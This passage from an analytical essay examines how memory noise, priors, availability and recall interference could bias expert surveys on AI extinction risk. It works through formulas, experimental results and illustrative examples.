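
The variance takes one more step. Each mark adds d(1 − d) to the variance of the count, whether it is a 1 or a 0, and the misreadings are independent. The count therefore has a variance of md(1 − d), and dividing the count by m divides its variance by m²:

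variance = d(1 − d)/m.

With d = 0.05, the standard deviation is 2.2 points for 100 remembered cases and 0.2 points for 10,000. The bias doesn't depend on the number of cases, m, so an expert who remembered a very large number of cases would give nearly the same wrong answer every time. Consistent answers on a retest are therefore no evidence against this kind of bias.

Asking more people does not help either. Suppose 2,778 people, the number who answered the 2023 ESPAI survey, each consult 100 cases about a risk whose remembered frequency is 0.1%. The average of their answers will be 5.1%, with a standard error of 0.04 points. In the terms of the error equation, a single answer has a mean squared error of about 29.7 squared points, of which 24.9 is squared bias. Averaging removes the other 4.8. (The median does better than the mean only when people consult very few cases. With ten zeros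 and d = 0.05, 60% of people misread none of them and answer 0%.)

Averaging the answers of people with different error rates doesn't remove the bias, because the group's bias is the average d multiplied by 1 − 2P. The different error rates also make people disagree. On a very rare event, someone with an error rate of 0.10 will answer about 10%, and someone with a rate of 0.01 will answer about 1%. In a survey that asks only about small risks, that difference would look like level noise, as if the first person were more pessimistic. Questions about very likely events would distinguish the two explanations, because the first person would give the lower answers there.

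### Splitting a risk into scenarios

Suppose a survey divides a risk into n scenarios that cannot happen together and asks about each one separately. Their remembered frequencies P₁ to Pₙ add up to P. Each answer contains its own d, so the expected sum of the answers is (1 − 2d)P + nd. The expected answer to a single question about the whole risk is (1 − 2d)P + d. The difference is

excess = (n − 1)d.

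With d = 0.05, the expected answer for a 1% risk is 5.9% when it is asked about in one question. If the risk is split into five scenarios of 0.2% each, the expected answer for each is about 5.2%, and the five add up to 25.9%. The 20-point difference between the two totals depends only on the number of scenarios, so under this model a far-fetched scenario adds as much to it as a plausible one.

Psychologists had long known that people's answers for the parts of an event tend to add up to more than their answer for the whole, but that their answers for an event and its opposite add up to about 100% on average. The model also predicts this exception. If the average answer for the event is (1 − 2d)P + d, the average for its opposite is (1 − 2d)(1 − P) + d, and the two add up to exactly 1. Costello and Watts point out that rival explanations have trouble with this exception. For example, if memory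 counts too many merely similar cases, both answers rise, so their sum should exceed 100%.

### Sums in which the errors cancel

The same algebra produces a sharper test. Probability theory requires that for any two events

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

If people answer as the model describes, each of the four answers is biased. But the sum adds two of them and subtracts the other two, so the d terms cancel and the sum should average zero.

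Costello and Watts first checked this on data that Costello had collected for an earlier study, in which 83 people judged the weather in Ireland. They judged single events such as "cloudy" and "cold" and combinations such as "cloudy and cold" or "cloudy or cold". About half gave the probability for a randomly selected day, and the others gave the number of such days in 100. With 12 pairs of events per person, there were 996 sums, which averaged 0.66 points on the 100-point scale.

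The individual answers were far less orderly. The sums had a standard deviation of 27 points, and in 49% of cases people committed the conjunction fallacy, rating "A and B" as more likely than one of its parts, which it cannot be. In the model, this happens because random error often reverses the order of the answers for "A" and "A and B" when their expected values are close together. If both answers have the same error rate, this reversal can happen at most half the time.

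The researchers then ran a new experiment with nine pairs of weather events and analysed the answers of 66 students. They also tested sums with unequal numbers of plus and minus signs, which should leave a remainder of d or 2d. "A only" means A without B.

| Combination of answers | Model | Average, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X = A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | −3.90 |
| Y = A + (B only) − B − (A only) | 0 | +3.82 |
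| Z1 = A + (B only) − (A or B) | d | 25.37 |
| Z2 = B + (A only) − (A or B) | d | 22.51 |
| Z3 = (A only) + (A and B) − A | d | 26.50 |
| Z4 = (B only) + (A and B) − B | d | 26.23 |
| Z5 = (A only) + (B only) + (A and B) − (A or B) | 2d | 48.74 |
| Z6 = (A only) + (B only) + 2(A and B) − A − B | 2d | 52.72 |

The contrast between averages near zero and averages near 25 matches the model's prediction for an error rate of about 0.25. Students with higher estimated error rates also committed the conjunction fallacy more often (correlation 0.57).

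Some of the agreement between the model and the data is weaker than it looks. X and Y each average about four points from zero, which is more than three standard errors if the 594 sums are independent. Costello and Watts report that the two together average almost exactly zero, but the model predicted zero for each. The doubling in Z5 and Z6 is not separate evidence, because Z5 is Z2 plus Z4, and Z6 is Z3 plus Z4. The figure for Y also looks like a mistake, because Y equals Z4 minus Z3 and so should average about −0.3. With that value, Y fits the prediction well, but X and Y together average about −2.

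A later version of the model accounts for an error in the earlier prediction about X. In *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, Costello, Watts and Fisher assume that people make more mistakes with combined events, at a rate of d + Δd. The average of X then becomes 2Δd[P(A) + P(B) − 1], which is negative when both events are fairly rare. The extra error also allows conjunction fallacies in more than half of answers. This is necessary to explain the best-known demonstration, in which more than 80% of people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

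Costello and Watts argue that if people used rough mental shortcuts instead of something like counting, there would be no reason for the errors in four separate answers to cancel so closely. This is a fair challenge to theories based on shortcuts, but it is weaker evidence that people misread their memories, because a quite different process predicts exactly the same averages.

### A prior instead of misreading

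It would be rash to conclude that every throw at a coconut hits after seeing a single successful throw, and people who lose the lottery every week don't conclude that winning is impossible. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, build a model on this kind of caution. In their model, people draw N cases from memory or imagination and read them all correctly. If S of the cases contain the event, people combine that count with a prior, a general expectation about probabilities that they hold before looking at any cases, rather than simply answering S/N.

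The prior is a symmetric beta distribution with one parameter, β. At β = 1 it treats all probabilities as equally likely. Below 1 it is U-shaped, meaning that most events are expected to be either very likely or very unlikely. Its effect on the answer is the same as adding β imaginary cases with the event and β without it:

answer = (S + β)/(N + 2β).

On average S is NP, so the expected answer is [N/(N + 2β)]P + β/(N + 2β). If we write d for β/(N + 2β), this becomes (1 − 2d)P + d, the same formula as before. A person who draws 18 cases and has β = 1 gets d = 1/20 = 0.05, so the table of expected answers above applies to her unchanged, as do the excess for split scenarios and the sums that cancel.

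In this model, the pull towards the middle is a sensible response to having few cases. Suppose probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and a person draws one case. Answering 0% or 100%, depending on that case, gives an average squared error of 1/6. Answering one third or two thirds, which the formula gives when β = 1, reduces this to 1/18. Zhu and colleagues therefore consider "bias" a misleading word for the result.

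The prior's effect is still a bias for someone reading a survey of experts. The prior improves answers on average over many kinds of event, but it makes them worse for events known to be rare. Averaging many people's answers doesn't remove this bias. If 2,778 people each draw 18 independent cases, the group has about 50,000 cases, and one person who had seen them all would hardly need the prior. But each person adjusts their answer as much as 18 cases warrant, and the average keeps the full adjustment. This is one reason why some pooling rules move a combined probability back towards 0 or 1.

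The two models make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. In the noise model, a person estimates a conditional probability as a ratio of two corrupted counts, while in the Bayesian sampler she estimates it the same way as any other probability. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about two pairs of closely related descriptions of English weather, the rare "icy" and "frosty" and the common "normal" and "typical". The noise model predicts that four combinations of the answers will each average zero, while the Bayesian sampler predicts positive averages for the rare pair and negative ones for the common pair. The observed averages were all positive for the rare pair, and three of the four were reliably negative for the common pair.

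When the researchers fitted the Bayesian sampler and the noise model to each person's average answers, the sampler fitted better for 40 of the 59 people. In a second experiment, with less closely related events, it fitted better for 52 of 84. The result was less clear for the full spread of people's answers, where the noise model did as well or better once the researchers allowed larger samples. A small change to the noise model also makes its predictions for conditional probabilities identical to the sampler's, so average answers cannot show which model is right.

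### What the scatter reveals

The scatter can separate them, because the prior enters after the counting and the misreading enters during it. The comparison needs a version of the noise model that Costello and Watts (2018), in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, describe, in which a person draws N cases at random and does not read every mark in memory. The expected answer is the same. Call it μ. Each case she draws has a probability μ of being read as positive, so

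variance = μ(1 − μ)/N.

In the Bayesian sampler only the count S varies, and the prior shrinks its effect. The variance is (1 − 2d)²P(1 − P)/N. Replacing P with (μ − d)/(1 − 2d) turns this into

variance = [μ(1 − μ) − d(1 − d)]/N.

Both formulas describe an arch that is highest at 50%. The first reaches zero at answers of 0% and 100%, and the second at d and 1 − d. Suppose an event appears in none of a person's cases, with d = 0.05 and N = 18. Under the noise model, she answers 5% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points because the number of cases she misreads varies. Under the Bayesian sampler, she always counts zero and answers exactly 5%.

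Sundh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, expressed this as a regression. They used experiments in which each person answered every question three times, calculated the mean μ and variance of the three answers, and regressed the variance on μ(1 − μ). The noise model and the Bayesian sampler both predict a slope of 1/N, but the noise model predicts an intercept of zero and the Bayesian sampler predicts a negative intercept, −d(1 − d)/N. Two of the data sets came from Zhu and colleagues' earlier experiments and two were new. In the fourth, people judged the probability of single future events, such as an early general election in Britain.

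| Experiment | Intercept | Cases drawn (N) | Prior (β) | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, weather | −0.026 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.076 |
| 2, weather | −0.007 | 6.7 | 0.35 | 0.047 |
| 3, weather | −0.024 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.080 |
| 4, future events | −0.006 | 6.4 | 0.29 | 0.041 |

All four intercepts were reliably negative. The estimates of β are close to 0.27, the value Zhu and colleagues had obtained from how often English texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely". Typing errors and misunderstandings add variance, so they would tend to hide a negative intercept and could not easily create one.

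This is good evidence that people adjust their answers after counting, but not that they read their memories correctly, because misreading moves a person along the same arch without changing the intercept. Sundh and colleagues accept that people may both misread and adjust, and note that a model with large enough random error on the log-odds scale can also produce a negative intercept. Most participants were British students, and three answers give only a rough estimate of a person's variance. In the fourth experiment, only 24 of 111 people had a statistically significant individual intercept.

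The results count against the simplest form of the noise model, in which people read every mark. In that form, the variance is d(1 − d)/m at every probability, so a plot of variance against probability would be flat, but the data show an arch. The results also count against any theory that adds random error of constant variance to a fixed answer.

### No stored case of extinction

These models can be applied to AI only as an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured d among AI experts. No one remembers a case in which AI wiped out humanity, so T is zero. If an expert consults some set of relevant cases, such as past technologies, the expected answer under the noise model is d. If d is 0.05, the expected answer is 5%, which happens to be the median answer for extinction or a similar catastrophe in the 2023 ESPAI survey.

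The match proves nothing, because 0.05 was chosen here for convenience. The Irish students' error rate would give an answer of 25%. According to Sundh and colleagues, later work on the model has generally assumed a rate of about 0.1, which would give 10%.

Actual forecasts limit how large d can be, because the expected answer in either model is never lower than d. The median superforecaster in the XPT put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. If those are typical answers for the people concerned, their error rates can't be much above 0.01 and 0.06. Either these forecasters misread far fewer cases than the students did, or they don't arrive at such numbers by counting. Neither model describes a forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of several steps or starts from a published estimate.

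The noise model has a harder problem when an expert has no relevant cases at all, because m is then zero and the estimate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Costello and Watts suggest that people then imagine possible futures and count those that contain the event. They cite evidence that remembering the past and imagining the future are very similar mental processes. Sundh and colleagues find it odd that people should make the same mistakes with a scenario they have just imagined as with an old memory. With no cases, the Bayesian sampler's formula gives β/2β, so a person who can neither remember nor imagine anything relevant answers 50%. If she imagines ten futures, none with a catastrophe, and her β is 0.29, she answers 2.7%.

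When experts imagine the cases, P is only the share of imagined futures that end in extinction. The models describe how an expert's answer departs from that share, which may itself be far from the real risk, depending on which futures come to mind.

If d were known, one could reverse the formula and recover P as (answer − d)/(1 − 2d). For small risks, the result depends almost entirely on d. An answer of 5% becomes 4.1% if d is 0.01, 1.1% if d is 0.04 and zero if d is 0.05. For LEAP's question about a deadly or very costly AI-driven event, where the median was 62%, d hardly matters, since the corrected figure is 62.2% with a d of 0.01 and 63.3% with a d of 0.05. A panel could estimate its own d by asking for the probability of HLMI by 2040, of HLMI by 2040 with a later catastrophe, and of HLMI by 2040 without one. The estimate is the amount by which the last two answers together exceed the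 first, which is Z3 in the students' table.

Feedback may remove the bias even when the misreading continues. Costello and Watts apply their model to an experiment in which people watched coloured circles come out of a hidden box and repeatedly estimated the share of one colour. The share sometimes changed without warning, yet the median estimates followed it with no systematic bias. They suggest that people compare a noisy count of recent circles with an equally noisy expectation based on their current estimate. If the true share is p, the estimate is e and the error rate is d, the two agree when (1 − 2d)e + d = (1 − 2d)p + d, which means e = p. In their simulations, an error rate of 0.1 in both the count and the expectation gave unbiased estimates, while the same rate in the count alone gave the usual pull towards the middle. People who forecast extinction have no stream of outcomes to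 compare with their estimates.

### Overconfident and underconfident at once

Before these models existed, psychologists had two bodies of research that seemed to contradict each other. In one, researchers knew the objective probability, usually because they had set it, and found that people's estimates were not extreme enough. In the other, researchers tested calibration by grouping questions according to the answers people had given. Ariely and colleagues report that these calibration studies generally found estimates that were too extreme, with clear exceptions.

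In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on which variable the researcher held fixed. They also showed that adding random error to accurate private judgements is enough to produce both.

In an invented example, a forecaster answers 300 questions using only 10%, 50% and 90%. The true probability is 10% for a hundred of the events, 50% for another hundred and 90% for the rest. She usually gives the right answer, but a fifth of the time she is one step off.

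| Real chance | She says 10% | She says 50% | She says 90% | Average answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 0 | 18% |
| 50% | 10 | 80 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 20 | 80 | 82% |
| Share of events that happen | 14% | 50% | 86% | |

She looks underconfident if we hold the real chance fixed and read along a row, because her answers average 82% for events with a real chance of 90%. The same 300 answers make her look overconfident if we hold her answer fixed and read down a column, because the event happens 86% of the time when she says 90%. The same effect gave the four experts' spring and autumn answers different regression slopes depending on which came first.

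Real data show the first pattern clearly. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* reports an experiment in which researchers could use the sequence of images each person had seen to calculate how confident that person ought to be. Reported confidence scattered around this ideal with a standard deviation of 13 points, and rose by only 7.8 points for every 10 that the ideal rose. The reports were pulled towards about 73%, where the fitted line crosses the ideal, rather than towards 50% as both models above predict. Where the ideal was 50%, people reported about 55%. Confidence in a choice between two options normally runs from 50% to 100%, so 73% is close to the middle of the scale people were using.

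The two readings also suggest opposite corrections for a small probability. The row shows that the forecaster overstates a real chance of 10%, while the column shows that her answers of 10% are too low, because a few of them belong to events with a real chance of 50%. Someone who has only her answer needs the column, which depends on the mix of questions. If she had faced 1,000 events with a real chance of 10%, and still a hundred of each of the others, the events she put at 50% would happen only 26% of the time, even with the same error rates. To correct an expert's 5% for human extinction in this way, we would need to know how often risks of that kind turn out to be real, and we have no set of past cases from which to estimate that.

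## How the cases that come to mind shape answers about AI

In the noise model, people recall a representative set of cases but misread some of them. An older line of research attributes the error to which cases people recall in the first place. An expert who has just read about an AI system deceiving its testers might read all her memories correctly and still give too high a probability, because she recalled that report but not hundreds of uneventful deployments.

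### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. Someone might estimate the local divorce rate, for instance, by thinking of divorces among friends. The shortcut usually works because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

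To test this, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are much easier to think of by their first letter. Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for every letter was that it comes first twice as often as third, but K actually comes third twice as often as first. Paying people for accuracy had no effect in another version of the study, so the rewards that LEAP and the XPT offer for accurate forecasts may not remove this kind of error either.

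People can judge how easily examples would come to mind without recalling many of them. Tversky and Kahneman gave 28 people seven seconds to estimate how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of other categories they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the average numbers people could actually name. Someone filling in a survey could form an impression within a few seconds of how easy AI disasters are to think of, without spelling out even one.

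### Six examples or twelve

People usually think of more examples when examples come easily, so the letter study can't show whether they judge by the ease or the number. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) separated the two in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*. They asked people to recall either six examples of their own assertive behaviour, which was easy, or twelve, which was hard, and then to rate how assertive they were. The people who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six, even though they had more evidence of being assertive. People asked for twelve examples of unassertive behaviour even rated themselves as more assertive than people asked for twelve examples of assertive behaviour.

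In a further experiment described by Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998), people could blame the difficulty on distracting music. The effect then reversed. People based their ratings on the number of examples, and twelve examples produced higher ratings than six.

If this carries over to AI, an expert who has to list two ways AI could cause a catastrophe might then give a higher probability than one who has to list twelve. But Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) points out that studies do not always find this effect, and that people sometimes go by the number of examples even though the experimenter chose that number. A theory that allows for both ease of recall and the number of examples can explain either a rise or a fall in the probability, so it is little help in predicting how writing out reasons affects the answers of LEAP's panellists.

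### Judged causes of death

In 1978 Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues studied how well people judge the frequency of causes of death, partly by asking which of two causes was more common. According to the Read the Sequences essay *Availability*, people thought accidents caused about as many deaths as disease, although disease caused about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. People overestimated rare causes such as botulism and floods, and underestimated heart disease.

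The errors about botulism and heart disease fit the noise model's pull towards the middle. The error about homicide is harder to explain this way. The pull shrinks the gap between the average answers for two causes, but it cannot reverse their order if people misread both kinds of case at the same rate and that rate is below one half. Something else must raise the answers for homicide relative to suicide, and the obvious candidate is that people talk about homicide more.

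That advantage could arise in two ways. People may hear about more murders than suicides, so their memories are a biased sample before they try to recall anything. Or they may have stored both in the right proportions but find the murders easier to retrieve. An AI expert who learns about AI incidents from the press has a biased sample, and more careful recall won't correct it.

### Similarity and interference

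Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *Memory and Probability*, assume that memory holds cases in their true proportions, so any error must come from retrieval. In their model, a question acts as a cue that brings similar memories to mind. Memories also compete, so that one memory can keep another out, which psychologists call interference. If S(e, H) is the similarity between a memory e and a hypothesis H, then

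chance of recalling e = S(e, H) / (sum of S(u, H) over all memories u).

A person judges a hypothesis against its alternative by recalling several memories for each, discarding those that don't belong and counting the rest. Her answer is the hypothesis's share of all the memories she kept.

Suppose an expert remembers 100 AI projects, of which 10 caused serious harm, and a project is half as similar to projects of the other kind as to those of its own. When she thinks about harmful projects, the 10 harmful ones have a weight of 1 each and the other 90 have a weight of 0.5 each, so her chance of recalling a harmful one is 10/(10 + 45), or 18%. When she thinks about harmless projects, her chance of recalling a harmless one is 90/(90 + 5), or 95%. Her estimate of the harmful share will average about 18/(18 + 95), or 16%, when the true share is 10%.

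Her answer will also vary, because she draws different memories each time. In the model, the standard deviation is roughly 6 percentage points with 20 draws for each hypothesis and about 3 with 80, but the average is 16% in both cases. Searching her memory for longer would therefore make her more consistent without removing the bias.

Bordalo and colleagues tested the model on students at Bocconi University. They showed each student 40 words, one at a time, then asked for the chance that a word drawn at random from the list was an animal. About 240 students saw each version.

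| Words shown | Alternative in the question | Average error, in points | Animals among words recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% animals, 80% people's names | "anything else" | +2.5 | 40% |
| 40% animals, 60% people's names | "anything else" | +1.0 | 54% |
| 40% animals, 60% unrelated words | "anything else" | +12.7 | 66% |
| 40% animals, 60% people's names | men's names, women's names | −1.1 | 50% |

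Replacing the names with unrelated words such as "sled", "pure" and "half" raised the error from 1 to 12.7 points, although the share of animals was still 40%. Names remind people of other names, but "sled" does not remind anyone of "pure", so little besides the animals came to mind. The average answer exceeded 50%, which a simple pull towards the middle cannot explain. Splitting the names into men's and women's made them easier to recall and lowered the answer for animals.

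Students who recalled relatively more animals also gave higher probabilities. The researchers note that both may depend on how easily the memories come to mind, so the recalled words need not have caused the estimates.

A question about human extinction caused by AI is somewhat like the animals among unrelated words, because it describes one fairly specific kind of event and the alternative is every other way the century could go. The model therefore predicts an answer that is too high. But it also predicts that people neglect unusual possibilities when nobody mentions them. Someone who thinks about "causes of death other than flood" will recall heart attacks and forget tornadoes. An expert who considers AI catastrophe in general may likewise think only of the standard scenario and miss several odd ones, which would make her answer too low. An experiment with word lists can't show which error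 is larger for AI.

### Imagining a risk without past cases

The expert in the example above had harmful projects to count. For an event that has never happened, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining the Future*, propose that people use whatever they do remember to imagine it. A memory of a death from pneumonia, for example, can help someone picture a death from COVID. Each memory has some chance σ(e) of letting the person imagine the event, and σ is higher for memories that are more similar to it. With S(e) for the similarity of each memory to the event, the average estimate is

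estimate = (sum of σ(e) × S(e)) / (sum of S(e)).

Suppose an expert estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe and has only ten relevant memories, all of earlier technologies that turned out fine. Each has a similarity of 0.2 and a 2% chance (σ) of helping her imagine a catastrophe, so her estimate is 2%. Then she sees a film in which machines turn on people. It is fiction, but it is vivid and resembles the event in the question, so its similarity is 0.5 and its σ is 40%. Her estimate rises to (10 × 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.4)/(10 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.24/2.5, or 9.6%. Later she reads about ten old AI projects that never delivered what their founders promised, each with a similarity of 0.1 and a σ of 1%. They contain no evidence that AI is safe, but they reduce the film's weight in her estimate.

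| Memories | Chance that the film comes to mind | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten earlier technologies | none | 2.0% |
| The same, plus the film | 20% | 9.6% |
| The same, plus the film and ten failed projects | 14% | 7.1% |

In this model, a new memory raises the estimate only if its σ is higher than the current estimate, so the same news can move two experts' estimates in opposite directions. Suppose both read about a chatbot that threatened a user, and the story has a similarity of 0.3 and a σ of 5%. The estimate of the expert who remembers only the ten technologies rises from 2.0% to 2.4%. The estimate of the one who has also seen the film falls from 9.6% to 9.1%, because the chatbot story partly displaces the more frightening film.

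The full model also allows for people who recall a statistic and report it. There is no statistic for extinction by AI, and the closest substitute is a published survey result. If an expert remembers that earlier respondents said 5% and repeats that figure, the survey gains a response that contains no new judgement.

Bordalo and colleagues developed the model to explain surveys of 4,525 Americans in 2020. The median respondent thought that 3.3% of people infected with COVID would die, and the mean was 8.6%, when scientists put the figure at about 0.7%. People who had recently been in hospital for something else gave an average of 11.8%, compared with 7.9% for everyone else, though their own illness was little evidence of how deadly the virus was for the whole population. The oldest respondents were less pessimistic than the youngest, even about their own risk, which was far higher. The researchers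 attribute this to a lifetime of other memories that compete with COVID. By the same reasoning, a researcher who has lived through several AI booms should react less to a new AI model than a newcomer does.

These are correlations, and people who have been in hospital differ from others in many ways. All the variables together accounted for only about 13% of the variation in answers. A later experiment with 3,000 people gives firmer evidence because it randomly assigned who recalled what. Before estimating their risk from a severe cyberattack over the next five years, some people described their own experience of identity theft, money troubles or the death of a loved one. Among those who had lived through the event they were asked about, describing identity theft raised estimates by 0.22 standard deviations and describing money troubles by 0.12. Describing a death had no clear effect on average,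 but it raised estimates by 0.22 among people who saw it as relatively similar to a cyberattack.

The experiment gives less support to interference, the idea that recalling one relevant experience weakens the influence of the others. The estimated effect was not statistically significant in the whole sample (p = 0.21). It was clear only in the half of the sample that relied more on experience, according to the researchers' indirect measure.

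### What an AI expert can remember

An expert considering an AI catastrophe can draw on past technologies, earlier predictions about AI, the latest models and a lot of fiction. Noah Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum about conversations with friends and family, describes people who dismiss the risk because earlier scares about technology came to nothing, or because it sounds like science fiction. This evidence is anecdotal and isn't about experts, but the same cases may come to mind for experts, who know the same history and films.

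The formula for imagined risks does not discount fictional memories. An expert will presumably discount them somewhat herself, but a film can still shape how she pictures a catastrophe. Real experience can mislead in a similar way. In the COVID surveys, people who had caught the virus and survived were more pessimistic about other people's chances, though survival should arguably have reassured them. An engineer who has watched a model misbehave harmlessly might likewise find disaster easier to imagine.

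The same memory can affect an expert's answers to different questions in different ways. Memories of failed AI projects and of predictions that missed their dates make it harder to imagine HLMI by 2040. But an expert who remembers that the designers of those projects misjudged what their systems would do may find a loss of control easier to imagine. Experts with different careers would then disagree by different amounts, and perhaps in different directions, from one question to the next, which is called pattern noise.

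### People who had hardly thought about it

ESPAI allows a rough comparison between people with many relevant memories and people with few. The median probability of extinction or a similar catastrophe was also 5% among researchers who had talked about smarter-than-human machines a few times at most. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, according to AI Impacts.

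A simple availability theory does not easily explain this, since it predicts much higher answers from people who have spent years with AI disaster scenarios. The similarity account explains it better, because those people have also read many replies to the scenarios, which compete with the scenarios for recall. But that account could have explained almost any result, because the survey recorded how much people had thought about the subject and not what came to mind as they answered. Worry may also lead people to think about the subject, which would produce higher answers among those who had thought more about it, even if recall had no effect.

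The 5% from people who had barely considered the question is also hard to explain. They may have drawn on films or other technologies, or they may have had no particular case in mind and just wanted a number that meant "unlikely but possible".

The 2023 survey allows a better test. A random half of the respondents answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. If recalling everyday harms makes people think less about extinction, this half should give lower answers than the other half to the extinction question at the end. The difference might be small, since everyone had answered other questions about AI by then.

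### Five hundred people and eleven arguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a more direct attempt to change what people have in mind. In the largest of four informal polls, about 500 members of the American public estimated how likely very advanced AI is to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each then read one of eleven arguments for AI risk and made the estimate again.

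The arguments had very little effect. After reading one, 20% of people raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3% from 24% (the median was 11%). If 100 people raised their probability and 75 lowered it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifteen. If the 15% who lowered their probability after reading an argument for risk did so at random, a similar share probably raised theirs at random, which would leave only about 5% whom the arguments persuaded.

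One of the eleven arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from the bottom for raising probabilities. AI Impacts thought that overall it looked much like the real arguments.

The arguments that raised probabilities the most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of agent did less well. This fits the idea that people imagine new risks by drawing on what they already know, but the differences were small and AI Impacts did not ask what people remembered. An argument that experts take the risk seriously did worst. It mentioned a figure of 5%, and a commenter suggested that this led people with higher estimates to lower them.

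The first poll had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of its 40 participants, 21 lowered their probability and only 7 raised it, even though many of them called the argument fairly compelling. That resembles interference, with the counterargument displacing the argument in people's minds. But a counterargument is also a reason to lower one's probability, so people who weighed both sides carefully might have lowered theirs too. The evidence comes from members of the public who were new to the arguments, and experts who have known them for years may react even less.

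### Before and after o3

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and the forecasts submitted after the announcement were generally higher.

Someone who favours the availability explanation would say that o3 was on everyone's mind, but it was also excellent evidence. It scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best score was 2%. By the end of 2024, o3 had already beaten the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement. Keeping to the old forecast after that would have been a clear mistake.

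The respondents before and after were also different people. The organisers promoted the survey on Twitter and through their own networks, and some well-known researchers shared their forecasts. The later respondents may therefore have held different views from the start, in which case the averages could have risen without anyone changing their answer.

The effects of recall and evidence can in principle be separated. The survey also included a question about what share of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. A high mathematics score is weak evidence about that share, so a large jump in forecasts of it would suggest recall. Timing could also help, because evidence from o3 stays relevant until better evidence replaces it, whereas a vivid memory has less influence as other things happen. If the same forecasters' estimates jumped in January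 and fell back by April, with no disappointing news in between, recall would be the more likely explanation. In the COVID surveys, pessimism was lower the more time had passed since the local peak, which Bordalo and colleagues interpret as fading memory. But a good forecaster might also have become less worried as the wave receded, so timing is not decisive.

Forecasters may also have overreacted to good evidence. In that case, o3 justified part of the rise, and only the rest could be an error of recall. Comparing the averages before and after shows only the total rise, so it can't separate the two parts.

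### Shared news and changing memories

AI experts follow the same announcements and often read the same essays, so their recall errors are likely to be correlated. Suppose that 2% is the right answer in the example of the film, and that everyone starts with the same ten memories of earlier technologies. If half of a large panel has seen the film, half will answer 9.6% and half 2%. The average is 5.8%, so the squared bias and the variance are each about 14.4, and the mean squared error is about 29. Once the whole panel has seen the film, everyone answers 9.6%. The variance falls to zero, but the mean squared error doubles to about 58 because the average is further from the right answer.

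Unlike memories that much of the panel shares, private memories add to the noise among experts and tend to cancel out in the average. This is because one panellist may recall a stolen password and another a failed start-up, and there is no reason for these to push their answers in the same direction. A well-known film acts on each expert's memory in the same way as the stolen password, and differs only in how many panellists remember it.

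The mix of memories that comes to one person's mind also changes from day to day, partly by chance. Suppose the expert who remembers ten technologies, ten failed projects and the film thinks of only five memories before answering. On 46% of occasions the film will not be among them, and she will answer between 1% and 2%. If the film comes to mind once, she will answer about 9%, and if it comes to mind more than once, she will answer higher still. This difference between her answers is occasion noise, and it arises even if she reads every memory correctly.

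Her circumstances can also make some memories easier to recall than others. Bordalo and colleagues treat recency as a kind of similarity, because recent events share more of the present context. If seeing the film last night doubles its similarity in recall, her average estimate rises from 7.1% to 11.3%. This increase is noise if she happened to choose the film herself, but bias if the whole panel answers in the week of its release.

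Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that a reminder can have a large effect on people's forecasts, even about a subject they know well. In a survey of more than 4,000 Dutch households, they asked a randomly chosen group to recall a personal financial or health problem before forecasting inflation. The reminder raised the forecasts by about one percentage point, compared with an average of 5.5%, although it contained no news about prices. It also made people remember past inflation as higher, perhaps because recalling one bad experience brought others to mind.

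AI experts may be steadier than Dutch households, particularly if they work from a written model. A panel could test this by asking its members, right after each forecast, to list the cases they had thought of and rate how similar each was to the event being forecast. If a member's probability rose between two surveys, and her list had changed but the evidence had not, the change in which cases she recalled would be a good explanation.

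## How wording and response scales move answers about AI

Researchers usually have to wait for the outcome to learn whether a panel's average is biased, but they can run one check straight away by dividing the panel at random and asking each half for the same belief in different words. If the halves are large, the noise mostly cancels within each average, so any sizeable gap between the averages comes from the wording and is called a framing effect. Equivalent questions have the same right answer, so if the averages differ this much, at least one of them is biased.

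The gap also sets a minimum for the bias. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two averages and t the right answer. Then

(m₁ − t) − (m₂ − t) = m₁ − m₂.

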